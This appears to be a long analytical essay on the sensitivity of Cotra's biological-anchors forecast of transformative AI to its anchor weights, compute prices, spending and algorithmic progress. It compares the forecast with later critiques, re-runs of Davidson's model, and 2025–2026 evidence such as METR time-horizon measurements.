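Most of the probability in the early years comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. In 2030 a project can afford the equivalent of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, so more than half of this anchor's weight counts toward the 2030 probability. The anchor has only 5% of the weight but contributes about 2.7 of the 8 percentage points. The short-horizon anchor contributes another 4 points.

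Two sets of weights can also give similar medians but very different chances of transformative AI arriving early. Suppose one forecaster puts all 65 neural-network points on the medium horizon, and another splits them equally between short and long because she thinks either could be right but nothing in between. Their medians are 2051 and 2053, but the first gives about a 5% chance by 2030 and the second about 10%. That difference matters for deciding how urgently to prepare.

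Moving all the neural-network weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor raises the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 6% to 35%. It also moves the date at which the chance reaches 10% from about 2041 to about 2028. This 13-year shift is smaller than the 24-year shift in the median because effective compute grows faster in the early years of the forecast, so each order of magnitude takes less time.

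Putting all 65 points on the short horizon, the most favourable of these weights to short timelines, gives about a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Alexander complained that Cotra's sensitivity checks gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median forecast in 2026. Reweighting the horizons could have doubled that chance, but it would not have moved the median to around 2030.

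Part of the reason is that Cotra's calculation uses one fixed path for prices, budgets and algorithms. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model as overconfident because it treats the rates of progress in chips and algorithms as single values instead of distributions. Uncertainty about those rates would widen the forecast in both directions and raise the chance of a very early date, whatever the anchor weights.

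### Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions

Cotra also published a range around her own estimate. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* collects the main figures from Part 4 of her report.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra's best-guess median was 2050, and she described 2040 and 2090 as her most aggressive and most conservative plausible medians. The conservative median is further from her best guess partly because the forecast has affordable compute growing more slowly towards the end of the century, so each order of magnitude takes more years.

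The aggressive version has the same median as putting all the neural-network weight on the short horizon, but it gives a higher chance of transformative AI by 2036 (45% instead of 35%). Putting all the weight on the long horizon gives a median of 2064. No division of the 65 points among the three horizons gets close to the conservative median of 2090, so much of that delay must come from other inputs, such as slower trends or more weight on very large requirements. The aggressive and conservative versions each change several inputs from the best guess, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of the weights.

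Readers have disagreed about what the range means. Hadshar treated the aggressive and conservative versions as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median. A commenter on the Karnofsky critique objected to reading them as a formal interval, and had instead rerun a version of the model with explicit intervals for its inputs. The commenter's reading fits Cotra's own words better. She called any probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 2% to 45% potentially defensible, which describes what a reasonable person could believe, not a 90% chance that the true median lies between 2040 and 2090.

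### Hobbhahn's new weights

Hobbhahn reran the model in 2022, changing as few inputs as he could. His best guess gave a median of 2036, sixteen years before Cotra's. He also made an aggressive version and one he called his independent impression, where he adjusted the weights for disruptions the model leaves out.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version | Hobbhahn's independent impression |
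|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Reported median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| Approximate median with only the weights changed | 2051 | 2049 | 2042 | 2047 |

The last row applies his best-guess weights to Cotra's other inputs, using the same approximation as before. This moves the median only about two years earlier. He doubled the lifetime anchor's weight, but he also cut the genome anchor from 10% to 1%, so the anchors below the medium horizon still add up to 35%. Most of the weight he took from the evolution anchor went to the medium and long horizons.

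His best guess also changed three other inputs. He assumed a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. He assumed the compute requirement would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with her 2 to 3.5. He was slightly more pessimistic about chips, with the price of compute halving every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5.

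The smaller model has the largest effect. It reduces speed by 1.5 orders of magnitude, and each of these lowers training compute by 1.8 orders, so the requirement falls by 2.7 orders of magnitude on each neural-network anchor. Combined with his weights, this moves the approximate median from 2049 to 2040. The new rates for algorithms and chips then move it to 2037, within a year of the median he reported.

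| Inputs changed, one after another | Approximate median |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Anchor weights | 2049 |
| Model size relative to the brain | 2040 |
| Rates of progress in algorithms and chips | 2037 |

The order in which the changes are applied affects how much each seems to contribute. Faster algorithms would save about seven years instead of three if they were applied first, because the requirement would still be far from affordable at that point. The weights contribute about two years whether they are applied first or last.

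His aggressive version, by contrast, puts 56% of the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Those weights alone bring the median to 2042, about halfway to his 2032. Its other inputs are also more aggressive, since it assumes that a model needs only a tenth of the brain's computation and that better algorithms halve the requirement every 1 to 1.3 years.

His best guess also has a wide spread, with a 10% chance by about 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052, compared with about 2032 and 2085 for Cotra. The 75% date moved by 33 years, twice as far as the median. By that point, Cotra's forecast has spending at its ceiling and algorithms approaching their limits, so each order of magnitude he removed from the requirement saved many more years.

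## Which other inputs moved the date as much as the anchors did?

Cotra gave the anchors most of her attention and, as an early critic pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, spent relatively little time on chip prices, spending and algorithms. These inputs set how fast the available compute catches up with the requirement, so a mistake in any of them can move the date regardless of the anchor weights. In her spreadsheet, each one improves at a constant rate and then levels off at a limit.

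### Chip prices and budgets

Cotra assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys about 32% more FLOP each year. She limited the total improvement to nearly seven orders of magnitude, which this rate would reach in the late 2070s. Epoch AI's summary puts the limit at about six orders of magnitude, which would be reached around 2070. Either limit comes too late to affect a median near 2050, but the halving rate has a large effect on the median.

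Spending affects the median date mainly through its limit, because the largest budget, doubling every two years, reaches Cotra's ceiling in the early 2040s, well before that date. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, using the same approximation as for the anchor weights and a median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Approximate median |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
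| Spending doubles every year | 2051 |
| Spending doubles every four years | 2053 |
| Spending ceiling of 10% of GDP | 2048 |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 2055 |
| Price halves every 1.5 years | 2044 |
| Price halves every 4 years | 2057 |

If spending doubled every year, it would reach its ceiling around 2033, and the project would then have to wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms. Faster spending still raises the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 18% to about 23%.

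The early critic thought a 2.5-year halving time for the price of compute was too optimistic. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had strong records in forecasting contests, were also more pessimistic, with median answers implying that the price would halve about every 4.1 years. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, whereas Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. Her spending figure came closer than theirs. A reply under *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a 2025 revision of a later forecast, cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5.

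Another reader thought that a government spending 1% of GDP could buy far more compute per dollar than Cotra assumed. Nvidia charges about $33,000 for an H100, a chip used for AI training, but the reader estimated that Nvidia could break even at $1,500 and that a government could push for a price near that. Each dollar would then buy 22 times as much compute, which would bring the median forward to about 2045. The $1,500 is a rough guess that the reader inferred from the price of a gaming chip of similar size.

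### How Cotra arrived at the rate of algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Astral Codex Ten reprints her explanation of the figures.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, stopped each one when it matched the 2012 performance of a network called AlexNet, and counted the FLOP it had used. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the FLOP required had halved about every 16 months. They found a similar trend in commercial software for a standard kind of optimisation problem, where the time needed to solve a problem on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months for 21 years.

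Cotra knew of one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, a 2013 report by Katja Grace on six domains, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra did not examine it in detail and relied on Paul Christiano's view that it was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

She then lengthened these times to between two and three and a half years. The researchers in both studies worked on narrow problems with clear benchmarks that they could optimise for directly. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because none exists. Training one might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She saw "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to shorten the times instead.

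| Anchor | Compute needed halves every | Largest total gain | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10²⁶ |
| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 100-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10³⁴ |
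| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10³⁶ |

The forecast assumes the fastest algorithmic progress, and the most room for it, for the most demanding anchors, so the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors shrinks from thirteen orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten by 2100. The short-horizon figure for 2100 is a hundredth of 3 × 10³¹, but Cotra printed 10³¹ for 2020, which supports the explanation that she rounded her printed medians.

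### What happened to the growth rates

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's forecast and a later one with Epoch's data on actual growth. In the version of his comparison in Astral Codex Ten, physical compute for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow only about 1.3-fold a year.

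Alexander concluded that Cotra was close on spending and prices, left out the growing length of training runs, and was badly wrong about algorithms. He also writes that she expected 3.6-fold growth in total, but this looks like a slip, because 3.6 is the observed growth in physical compute. Her rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.4-fold a year if better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years, and about 2.6-fold if they halve it every two.

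Algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of the shortfall in growth relative to those rates, and physical compute for the rest, but algorithmic progress has a much larger effect on the date. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year until spending reaches 1% of GDP, the approximate median stays at 2051, because the ceiling still limits spending. If algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit on their total gain, the median moves to 2036. Making both changes moves it to 2035.

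Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would not have been enough, though, because Cotra also limited the total gains. She allowed the medium-horizon anchor a 1,000-fold gain over the whole century. At threefold a year, it would have reached that limit in little more than six years, in 2026. With her limits in place, threefold progress moves the median only to about 2047. Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have got the forecast very close is therefore true only if the correction also includes the limits.

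Part of the error came from Cotra's source and part from her adjustment to it. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. If Cotra had used it unadjusted and without limits, the median would have been about 2042. Her adjustment therefore moved the median roughly nine years later, and the difference between image classifiers and the frontier of AI moved it another six.

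In a comment on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander (apparently) defends Cotra by arguing that the image-classifier study was the only one available, and that even rounding its figure up would have given far too late a date. She did have Christiano's summary of Grace's report, but it pointed to similar or slower progress, so the defence mostly holds. A median of 2042 would still have been late by 2026 standards, though much less so than 2051.

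### How solid the threefold figure is

Alexander attributes the low estimate to task difficulty, which he says can change the apparent speed of progress tenfold. Researchers had already found the easy improvements for tasks like matching AlexNet, while the hardest tasks still have a lot of room for improvement. Cotra had worried that progress on a simple benchmark would overstate progress towards a transformative model, but if Alexander is right, it understated that progress.

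Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same threefold figure for the yearly fall in the cost of developing a model through new training techniques and better data. Other estimates differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. The median of its estimates is 16-fold a year, and its author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

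MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* casts doubt on using any single rate of algorithmic progress. Some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones, so the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline algorithm and none against another. Both Crox's calculation and Cotra's also assume that better algorithms act as a simple multiplier on compute, and Crox says they might not.

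These doubts make it hard to say what rate Cotra's spreadsheet should have used. Hers was too low by nearly all of these measures of large models, but that doesn't mean the compute needed for a transformative model has been falling threefold a year. That can't be measured because nobody has trained such a model.

### Re-running Davidson's model

Crox was updating a 2023 successor to Cotra's forecast by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, rather than Cotra's own spreadsheet. Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms improve at steady rates, whereas Davidson made their progress depend on research spending. He also let AI systems take over part of that research before they could do everything. He forecasts AI that could automate the whole economy, and his central estimate of the compute it needs is 10³⁶ FLOP. Alexander gives the resulting date as 2043, while Crox puts it at around 2040.

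Crox raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, slightly above the figure in Astral Codex Ten. He also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

His range across scenarios runs from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch's growth figures, but on their own these bring the date forward by only five or six years, about half of the change.

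Crox's lower requirement rests on his estimate that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. Davidson had put the gap between automating 1% of tasks and automating 20% at two orders of magnitude, and the gap from there to 100% at four more. On that scale, going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five orders of magnitude. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence and calls lowering the requirement the more debatable of his two changes.

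The re-run is limited evidence about Cotra's forecast because it has no biological anchors to weight and depends on a new guess at the compute requirement, the quantity her anchors were meant to estimate. Changing only the growth rates gives Crox a date of late 2034, close to the 2035 that the same kind of change gives in the approximation of Cotra's model. Both dates assume that algorithms can keep improving well beyond the limits she set.

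Growth of 10.7-fold or 12-fold a year can't last long either. Crox slowed it from 2025 onward in his scenarios, because by about 2030 the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to sustain it. He expected electricity to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP per training run, training data at about 10³⁰, and communication between chips at about 10³¹. Cotra's spreadsheet has no separate inputs for these constraints, and its median training run uses more than 10³² physical FLOP.

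### Does the forecast depend on hardware progress?

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's forecast on the grounds, as Alexander summarises them, that the whole model comes down to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a training run that uses as much compute as evolution did becomes affordable, and the details of the anchors hardly matter.

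Nostalgebraist changed the limit on how far the price of compute could fall. Cotra had expected about a 144-fold improvement from conventional advances in chips and a further 60,000-fold from less certain ones.

| Total improvement in FLOP per dollar | Chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold (144 × 6) | 52% |
| 86,400-fold (144 × 600) | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold (144 × 60,000) | 78% |

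An essay on failed predictions later misread these results and attributed the rise from 34% to 52% to a sixfold improvement, which would have made the model look absurd. A commenter who disclosed that he was Cotra's husband pointed out that the improvement was 864-fold, or about three orders of magnitude. The next four orders of magnitude add 26 points, or about six each, as one would expect if the requirement is spread over about twenty orders of magnitude.

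He also argued that hardware was less uncertain than nostalgebraist's range implied. Physics limits how far chips can improve, and ordinary extrapolation gives a lower bound. He thought the forecasts for the next ten or twenty years would not change much even across the whole range.

He is right about the near term, but the median is more sensitive. If the price of compute stopped falling around 2038, after a 144-fold drop from its 2020 level, the approximate median would move from 2051 to about 2064. Putting all the neural-network weight on the long horizon has the same effect. If the price stopped falling after an 864-fold drop, the median would be about 2057.

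Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is useful if one accepts it. The meteor comparison is too generous, because hardware progress is a number in the calculation, and Cotra had to choose both how fast it would go and where it would stop. His better point is that the assumption has mattered less than expected. If AI reaches the required level before chip progress breaks down, as he thinks likely, the limit on prices never takes effect.

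Nostalgebraist made the second part of the objection almost in passing. With no hardware progress, the remaining 34% depends on the forecast for algorithms, which Cotra had said was the part she had researched least. Alexander thought nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and wrong only about which guess.

### Growth rates as fixed values

Hobbhahn objects to Cotra's fixed growth rates and, separately, expects faster algorithmic progress, a view he formed with two more years of data than she had. A forecaster could have kept Cotra's central rates and still included uncertainty about them.

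Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had thought three rates equally likely: Cotra's 1.26-fold a year, the 1.7-fold of the image-classifier study, and threefold. In the approximation, with no limits on total gains, the chance of TAI by 2036 is 18% at the first rate, 27% at the second and 49% at the third. Averaging over the three would have raised the forecaster's chance of TAI by 2036 to 31%, from 18% with Cotra's rate alone, and moved the median from 2051 to about 2041.

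Someone in 2020 might well have given threefold progress less than a one-in-three chance, because neither of Cotra's sources had measured progress that fast. But she expected readers to disagree with her rate in both directions, and her single estimate did not reflect that range. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis using probability distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

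### The error in the date and the spread of dates

The true date is still unknown, so Cotra's forecast can only be judged against later forecasts, which Alexander puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Algorithmic progress explains more of the difference than any other single input. Correcting its rate and lifting its limits moves the approximate median by fifteen years. Hobbhahn's new anchor weights moved the median by two years, and even putting all the neural-network weight on the short horizon moves it by eleven.

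The compute requirement could still be a second source of error. Hobbhahn's smaller model moved the median by nine years, and Crox's lower requirement moved Davidson's date by eight years. If Cotra's requirement was also too high, algorithmic progress accounts for less of the error.

The anchors matter most for the spread of dates. With Cotra's growth rates and no limits on algorithmic gains, the middle half of the probability falls between about 2039 and 2067. All of that range comes from uncertainty about the compute requirement, and horizon length is a large part of that uncertainty. As Cotra's husband noted, varying the horizon widely for a brain-sized network produces roughly the same range of compute as going from one human lifetime to all of evolution.

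However, the number of years that the uncertainty about the compute requirement covers depends on the growth rates. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.26-fold, the middle half of the probability covers nine years, from about 2032 to 2041, instead of twenty-eight. The weights, the horizons and the uncertainty in orders of magnitude are the same in both cases.

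## What have AI systems since 2020 shown about these judgements?

Two years after finishing the draft, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 in *two year update on my personal ai timelines* (2022). She now gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 estimate for 2036 had been 15%. The increase to 35% multiplies the odds by about three, which implies that she considered what she had learned since 2020 about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

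### Why she shortened her forecast in 2022

Cotra gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Automating most of AI research would be enough to transform the world | The target, and through it the model's size and horizon |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Horizon |
| A language model scaled up to about the size of a brain deserves an anchor of its own | Horizon |
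| More investment, and help from AI itself, could speed up research | Growth |
| Deep learning had gone on improving with scale | The premise that 2020 methods would be enough |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted | The recent pace of progress |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed | The starting price of compute |

In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate AI research, because faster AI research would soon produce the rest. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made the field ten times faster, the work would take one year. The model could also be smaller, because one occupation is easier to automate than all of them. Programming also suits short-horizon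 training, because the internet holds a vast amount of code and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a paper about a biology experiment leaves out much of the work.

One commenter objected that researchers' time is not the main limit on AI progress. Testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute, and the computers run no faster if an AI designs the experiments. If that is right, a model that automates only AI research might not be transformative. The forecast would then have to target something closer to a general scientist again, and Cotra's reasons for a long horizon would still apply.

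Those reasons had rested mainly on the need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that anyone could cheaply train a model to do this. She had not yet seen, for example, a model that trains on many video games and then plays a new one decently after a few hours. She shortened the horizon because she had decided that the first transformative models would not need this ability. Nobody had measured a horizon in the meantime, so the shorter one was also a judgement.

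The extra anchor, which she called "GPT-N", has a horizon of about one subjective second, the value for a model that only predicts text. Her original short-horizon range had a median of 32 seconds, so the new anchor needs about a thirtieth as much compute, roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP compared with her published median of 10³¹.

If all 65 points of neural-network weight go on the short horizon and nothing else changes, the hand approximation gives a median of 2040, with 16% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. These figures are very close to her new forecast. The match is partly luck, since she also changed her views on growth and prices, and by 2050 the approximation gives about 71% against her 60%. Even so, the match shows that changing the horizon judgement alone could produce a revision of this size. Correcting the 2020 price of compute alone shifts the forecast by a little under four years.

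Cotra counted some evidence in the other direction. She had assumed that the data a network needs grows as the 0.8 power of its parameter count. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters to use compute most efficiently. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Cotra's brain-sized network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 9 × 10¹⁵ data points instead of 6 × 10¹⁴, which raises its training compute about 14-fold.

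Several readers found it odd that a better training method would push the forecast later. Anyone could go on using the old method, so the new one can only reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. They disagree with Cotra because her calculation fixes the network's size at a little above the brain's and works out how much data to train it on, whereas they hold the level of performance fixed. One critic added that animals can't easily get more data, because they would have to live longer, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with more data. A much smaller network trained on more data might then perform as well. The critics have the stronger argument, because TAI depends on what a model can do, and the brain's size was only a guide to that.

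Readers also questioned the shape of her new curve, which rises by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by one point a year in the decade after. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep growing that fast for long. If this growth ended without TAI, each later year would add less compute and so less probability. One reader accepted this but thought nobody could be confident that the slowdown would come around 2040.

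### What she has said in 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by then, meaning the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she withdrew the first prediction. She reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. She kept the 10% estimate, but wrote that for the first time she could see no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out full automation soon. Elsewhere in 2026, she expected that within a couple of years AI systems would be able to keep AI research going without people, even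 if badly, and that a couple of years after that they would matter more to the research than people do.

Cotra's latest statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). She wrote that, according to METR's findings, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. METR measured the pace with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

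She worked backwards from the doubling to what it implies about researchers:

- A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She used 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.
- Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times.
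- A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

One commentator notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if AI researchers keep getting faster as the models improve. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data the following week and found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure. The AI Futures Project was more persuaded by METR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI that is a better researcher than the best humans in 2027, unless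 somebody deliberately slows progress.

A doubled pace would make the anchor weights matter much less for the date. Epoch's measured growth in effective compute would rise from 10.7-fold a year to about 114-fold. The seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians, which take 27 years on her inputs, would then take less than three and a half years. This assumes that a doubled pace on an index of benchmark scores also means a doubled pace in effective compute, which METR's published evidence can't establish.

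### How the anchors compare with real training runs

Cotra's figure for physical compute in 2025 was nearly right. The forecast was that the largest project would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and five years of growth at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁶.

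The anchors are measured in FLOP using 2020 algorithms, so comparing the 2025 run with them requires multiplying its compute by an estimate of five years of algorithmic progress. The result depends heavily on which estimate one uses.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over five years | Largest 2025 run in 2020 terms | Anchor medians passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (Cotra's 2020 assumption) | 3-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | None |
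| 1.7-fold (image classifiers) | 14-fold | 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | None |
| 3-fold (Epoch's figure for large models) | 243-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Lifetime |
| 16-fold (the cost of catching up with an older model) | A million-fold | 5 × 10³² FLOP | Lifetime, short horizon |

The threefold figure is the most natural choice because it comes from the kind of large model that the anchors describe. It puts the 2025 run at about ten times the lifetime anchor's median and about one-eightieth of the short-horizon anchor's. On Cotra's inputs, a project could not have afforded this much compute until about 2031, so the industry was about six years ahead of her forecast, almost entirely because of better algorithms. If both trends continued for another fourteen months, the largest run of November 2026 would be near 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a fifth of the short-horizon median.

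### What has happened to the lifetime anchor

The computation of a human lifetime, before Cotra's adjustments, is 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run of 2025 used 500 times that in physical compute alone. A commenter on her 2022 update had already made this comparison with GPT-3. Its training took more computation than he estimated for a thirty-year-old's brain, but he thought it matched at most a tenth of what a brain does. The unadjusted figure was too low for the methods people used, and Cotra was right to raise it.

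The adjusted anchor has not necessarily failed too, even though its median is only 10²⁸ FLOP. Half of its distribution lies above the median, and because the spread is five orders of magnitude, much of that half is far above it. The next table uses the approximation from the earlier calculations to remove the part of each anchor below 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, then scales up the rest.

| Anchor | Weight in 2020 | Share of the anchor below the 2025 run | Weight if that share is wrong |
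|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 59% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Genome | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 4% | 32% |
| Long horizon | 15% | Under 1% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| None of these | 10% | 0% | 11% |

The lifetime anchor loses about half its weight, but it had only 5%, so the rest of the forecast hardly changes. Cotra's mixture had given only a 10% chance that this much compute would be enough, so the absence of TAI in 2025 matched her expectations and is weak evidence about whether 5% was a good weight. It would be stronger evidence against a weight of 50%.

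Even this overstates the evidence, because a project can have enough compute and still lack the data or training methods to use it well. Cotra's 2020 target has clearly not been met, since the world economy has not grown at 30% a year. The result is less clear for her 2022 target. If METR is right about Anthropic, models trained with roughly this much compute have begun to speed up AI research, but twice as fast is well short of the "manyfold" acceleration she had in mind.

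### What a METR time horizon measures

The evidence on horizons is harder to interpret, partly because the best-known data measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, not the horizon length used in the forecast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's results for software tasks by how long they take a human programmer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

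In a January 2026 note, one of the main METR researchers behind these figures tried to correct common misreadings. Models usually finish tasks much sooner than people do, so a time horizon does not describe how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task to the model, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 hours to 66. METR had few tasks long enough to find that model's limits, and people had timed themselves on only five of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The researcher thought the long-run slope, a doubling every six or seven months, was much more reliable than any single model's score.

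Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Cotra's effective horizon length can't vary by task, because it is one number for a whole training run.

Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to limits that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared METR's trend with data on employees' use of AI at OpenAI and Google. He found much shorter horizons on real research work. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also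 grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### How the training itself changed

The evidence on effective horizon length comes from how developers trained these models. They trained models up to GPT-4 mostly to predict the next word, which has a horizon of about a third of a subjective second. Later models also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a long attempt at a problem and gets a reward if a computer finds the answer correct. o1 was OpenAI's first model built to reason this way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* suggests that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model, which would mean that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further next-word prediction.

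One might expect this to have pushed the average horizon into Cotra's medium range. It probably hasn't. Suppose a fraction c of the training compute goes into attempts that each last one subjective hour, about 12,000 words, and the rest into predicting words at 0.3 seconds each. Dividing the compute in each part by its horizon gives the number of training signals, so the average horizon is

H = 1 / ((1 − c)/0.3 + c/3600).

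| Share of compute spent on hour-long attempts | Average horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 seconds |
| 50% | 0.6 seconds |
| 90% | 3 seconds |
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 99.9% | 4.6 minutes |

Even with 99.9% of the compute spent on hour-long attempts, the average horizon length stays within the short range, which ends at 17 minutes. Word prediction supplies so many signals for so little compute that it accounts for most of the signals counted.

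This seems to support the short-horizon anchor, but it also shows a weakness in using an average. If noisy rewards meant that judging each change took a hundred attempts, the long part would have a horizon of a hundred hours, and with 90% of the compute on it the average would still be 3 seconds. The average hardly depends on how hard the long part is, which is close to Rohin Shah's objection. Epoch's suggestion of giving each phase of training its own horizon and data requirement would avoid this problem, but forecasters would then need to know how many long attempts a transformative model requires, which Cotra's formula doesn't estimate.

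### Whether METR's results rule out the shortest anchor

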